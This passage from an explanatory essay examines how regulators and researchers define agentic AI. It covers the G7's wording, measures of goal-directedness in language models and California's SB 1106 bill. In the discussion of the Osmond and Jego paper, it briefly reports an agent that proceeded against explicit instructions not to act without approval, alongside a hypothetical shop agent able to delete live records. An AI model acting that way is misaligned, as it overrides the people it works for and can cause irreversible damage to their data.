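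Their broadest charge is that these texts confuse a model's capability with the design of the agent around it. One of their examples is from the G7, a group of large industrial democracies, which describes advanced AI as "the most advanced foundation models and generative AI systems". The wording gives these results:

| System | Covered by the G7's words? | Can it delete the shop's records? |
|---|---|---|
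| B, on one of the most advanced models, with no tools | Yes | No |
| C, on the same model | Yes | Yes |
| C, on a small, older model | Probably not | Yes |

The charge describes fairly well what the wording covers. The wording treats the first two systems alike and misses the third, and deleting a database takes little skill. The charge is less fair as an accusation of confusion, because by Osmond and Jego's own account the G7 does not treat agentic AI as a separate category, so it was not trying to define one. Singling out the most advanced models is reasonable if the concern is what a model is capable of, such as helping someone design a weapon. Capability also matters for agents, since a weak model run in a loop will fail at most long tasks.

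The complaint about degrees of autonomy is also only partly right. A system either has a loop or does not, but the permissions inside the loop vary, as they do across the OECD's four levels. Osmond and Jego use levels themselves when they object that regulators reserve the word "agentic" for Levels 4 and 5 and so leave out Level 3 agents.

The paper proposes regulating what developers control: system prompts, access to tools, the code that runs the loop, and sandboxing (confining software to a closed environment). This is the most useful part of the paper for step 4, because a court could ask who gave C the power to delete live records instead of asking what C was trying to achieve. But the claim that the system prompt and permissions strictly bound an agent's behaviour is too strong. Lemkin's agent proceeded despite reportedly having explicit instructions not to do so without approval, and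 only the permissions could have stopped it.

Osmond and Jego also propose their own definition, in which an agentic AI system "pursues defined goals" with minimal human intervention "once objectives are set". This restores the objectives clause and the old uncertainty about who defines the goals. What counts as "minimal" is also a matter of degree.

### Whether language models pursue goals

To say that a system *pursues* a goal is a stronger claim than to say that it produces outputs *for* an objective. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to measure how far models use the abilities they have towards a goal they are given. In simplified notation, their score is:

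$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{R_{\text{actual}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{full}} - R_{\text{random}}}$$

$R_{\text{actual}}$ is the model's average result, $R_{\text{random}}$ is the result of acting at random, and $R_{\text{full}}$ is the estimated result if the model made full use of its abilities. Suppose the task is to build a tall tower. If the model's towers average 17 centimetres, towers built at random average 15, and full use of the model's abilities would give 18, the score is two-thirds. A model that builds poorly can still score 1 if it makes full use of the abilities it has.

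The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on simulated blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres tall. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Its measurements were noisy, but it could repeat them. To estimate $R_{\text{full}}$, the researchers first asked each model only to estimate one block's height, then calculated how good its towers would be if it always measured that well.

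All the models measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each one only once and built a poor arrangement. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not enough to make it fully goal-directed. The models ranked in roughly the same order on different tasks, which suggests that the score measures something fairly stable.

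These models are old, and newer ones may do much better. The more lasting limit is that Everitt and colleagues tested only the goal in the prompt. Training that favoured short answers might make a model stop measuring early, so a low score could reflect a competing learned goal instead of a lack of goals.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, came closer to testing for unstated aims. They had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B move through grids towards a goal. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, so the model was not just relying on a familiar layout. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. This is a simple version of C's second step, though the prompt explained the key and the door.

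The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and three-quarters of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. In another test, two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model collected the key 67.3 per cent of the time. It reached the goal in 71.4 per cent of those runs, compared with 75.5 per cent on matching grids with no key.

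Under the Commission's guidelines, an implicit objective is one that an observer can deduce from behaviour, so one could say that this model had the objective of collecting keys. But it may equally have treated the prompt's mention of keys as a hint. The researchers also trained small programs to decode the model's internal activity, and recovered a rough map of the grid, with the approximate positions of the model and the goal, and some of the model's planned moves. This is evidence that the model represents the goal it was given, but it does not show whether collecting keys was also an objective. Arghal and colleagues state that there is no established method for reliably attributing goals to such systems.

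These results matter very little for the objectives clauses now in force. A system can produce outputs for an objective without pursuing it strongly, and the clauses don't classify systems by degree, so a score of two-thirds doesn't make a model only partly AI. The results would matter more under a law that made someone's liability depend on the agent's own goal, because a court would then need a method for identifying that goal, which researchers lack. They could also help a regulator that required tests before release, since a shop agent that gets sidetracked by irrelevant things is a hazard whether or not its behavior counts as pursuing a goal.

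### Bills and guidance that define agents

In March 2026 Osmond and Jego found no widely adopted, binding legal definition of agentic AI. California came close to enacting one. The state senate passed SB 1106, by Senator Christopher Cabaldon, by 39 votes to none. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, told the assembly committee that the bill would be the first state or federal law to define agentic AI. The committee's analysis sets out four competing versions:

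| Version | Words about goals | Other main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Bill as of June 2026 | "multistep or abstract objectives" | "Stochastic" AI that can act and can reach beyond its own network or command line |
| Advocacy group | "a defined goal" or "multistep or abstract objectives" | Several coordinated agents; a third alternative, acting for a user, needs no goal |
| Committee staff's suggestion | "complex objectives" | One or more agents that break down tasks, adapt, and select or carry out actions |
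| Senator's replacement, July 2026 | "multistep or abstract goals" | Breaks goals into tasks, adjusts without waiting for consent, and can act in the world |

The June version would have required a regulator to show that a system was stochastic, meaning that chance affects its outputs. The group objected that an agent built another way could be just as dangerous. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection agreed that the definition was too technical and narrow, and replaced it with the senator's new one.

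C easily meets the July version, which describes software that changes what it does in response to results, without first asking the user. That description fits steps 2 and 3 better than an ordinary objectives clause does, because it doesn't require tracing each sub-goal back to a person. It also treats acting without asking as a normal feature of an agent, whereas the older definitions mention only autonomy in general.

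B is harder to classify. The bill excludes a system that only responds to direct prompts and lacks "network egress or shell access", so it can neither send data out over a network nor run commands on a computer. A plain chatbot is therefore excluded. A chatbot that can search the web may not be, and it would count as an agent if planning a few searches amounts to breaking a goal into tasks. The amended bill, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1106* (2026), also has a drafting mistake, because its list of ways to act ends with "operating outside its own" and no noun follows.

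The bill refers to objectives twice. It defines agentic AI as a kind of AI system, and California's definition of AI already includes "explicit or implicit objectives". It then adds that agentic AI can "pursue multistep or abstract goals". This second reference excludes System A, the credit classifier, which has a single narrow task. The adjectives exclude it, rather than the word "goals", since the bill would cover practically the same systems if it said "carry out multistep tasks" instead.

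On 13 August the assembly's appropriations committee held the bill, which probably ended its chances in that session. The definition would have had little effect at first, because the bill only added agents to a state risk analysis and to the inventory. The committee had wanted broad wording because it expected other statutes to use the same definition.

The EU has no legal definition of an agent either. *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports a warning from Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, that the AI Act's definition might not capture agents' autonomous actions. The European Commission maintains that the Act's definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model are enough. The Commission seems to be right about coverage, since the Act's list of outputs includes decisions and is open-ended. Lagodinsky's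 worry applies more strongly to duties that depend on intended purpose. C's provider can state that C is for running a shop, but it cannot list in advance the steps C will take.

The Commission describes an agent as something that receives and processes input from its environment and acts on the result in ways that may affect that environment. This description doesn't mention a goal. It is close to the textbook's agent function, which maps percepts to actions, without the performance measure.

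Other authorities are divided over whether to mention objectives. In the definitions that Darous collects, Spain's data protection agency describes an agent as using language models "to achieve objectives", while Britain's describes software that carries out processes or tasks with varying sophistication and autonomy. New Zealand's guidance for businesses, which Osmond and Jego quote, refers to performing tasks "on behalf of a user or another system". The phrase "or another system" covers C's advertising agent, which is working for C, so nobody has to decide whose objective the ten advertisements serve.
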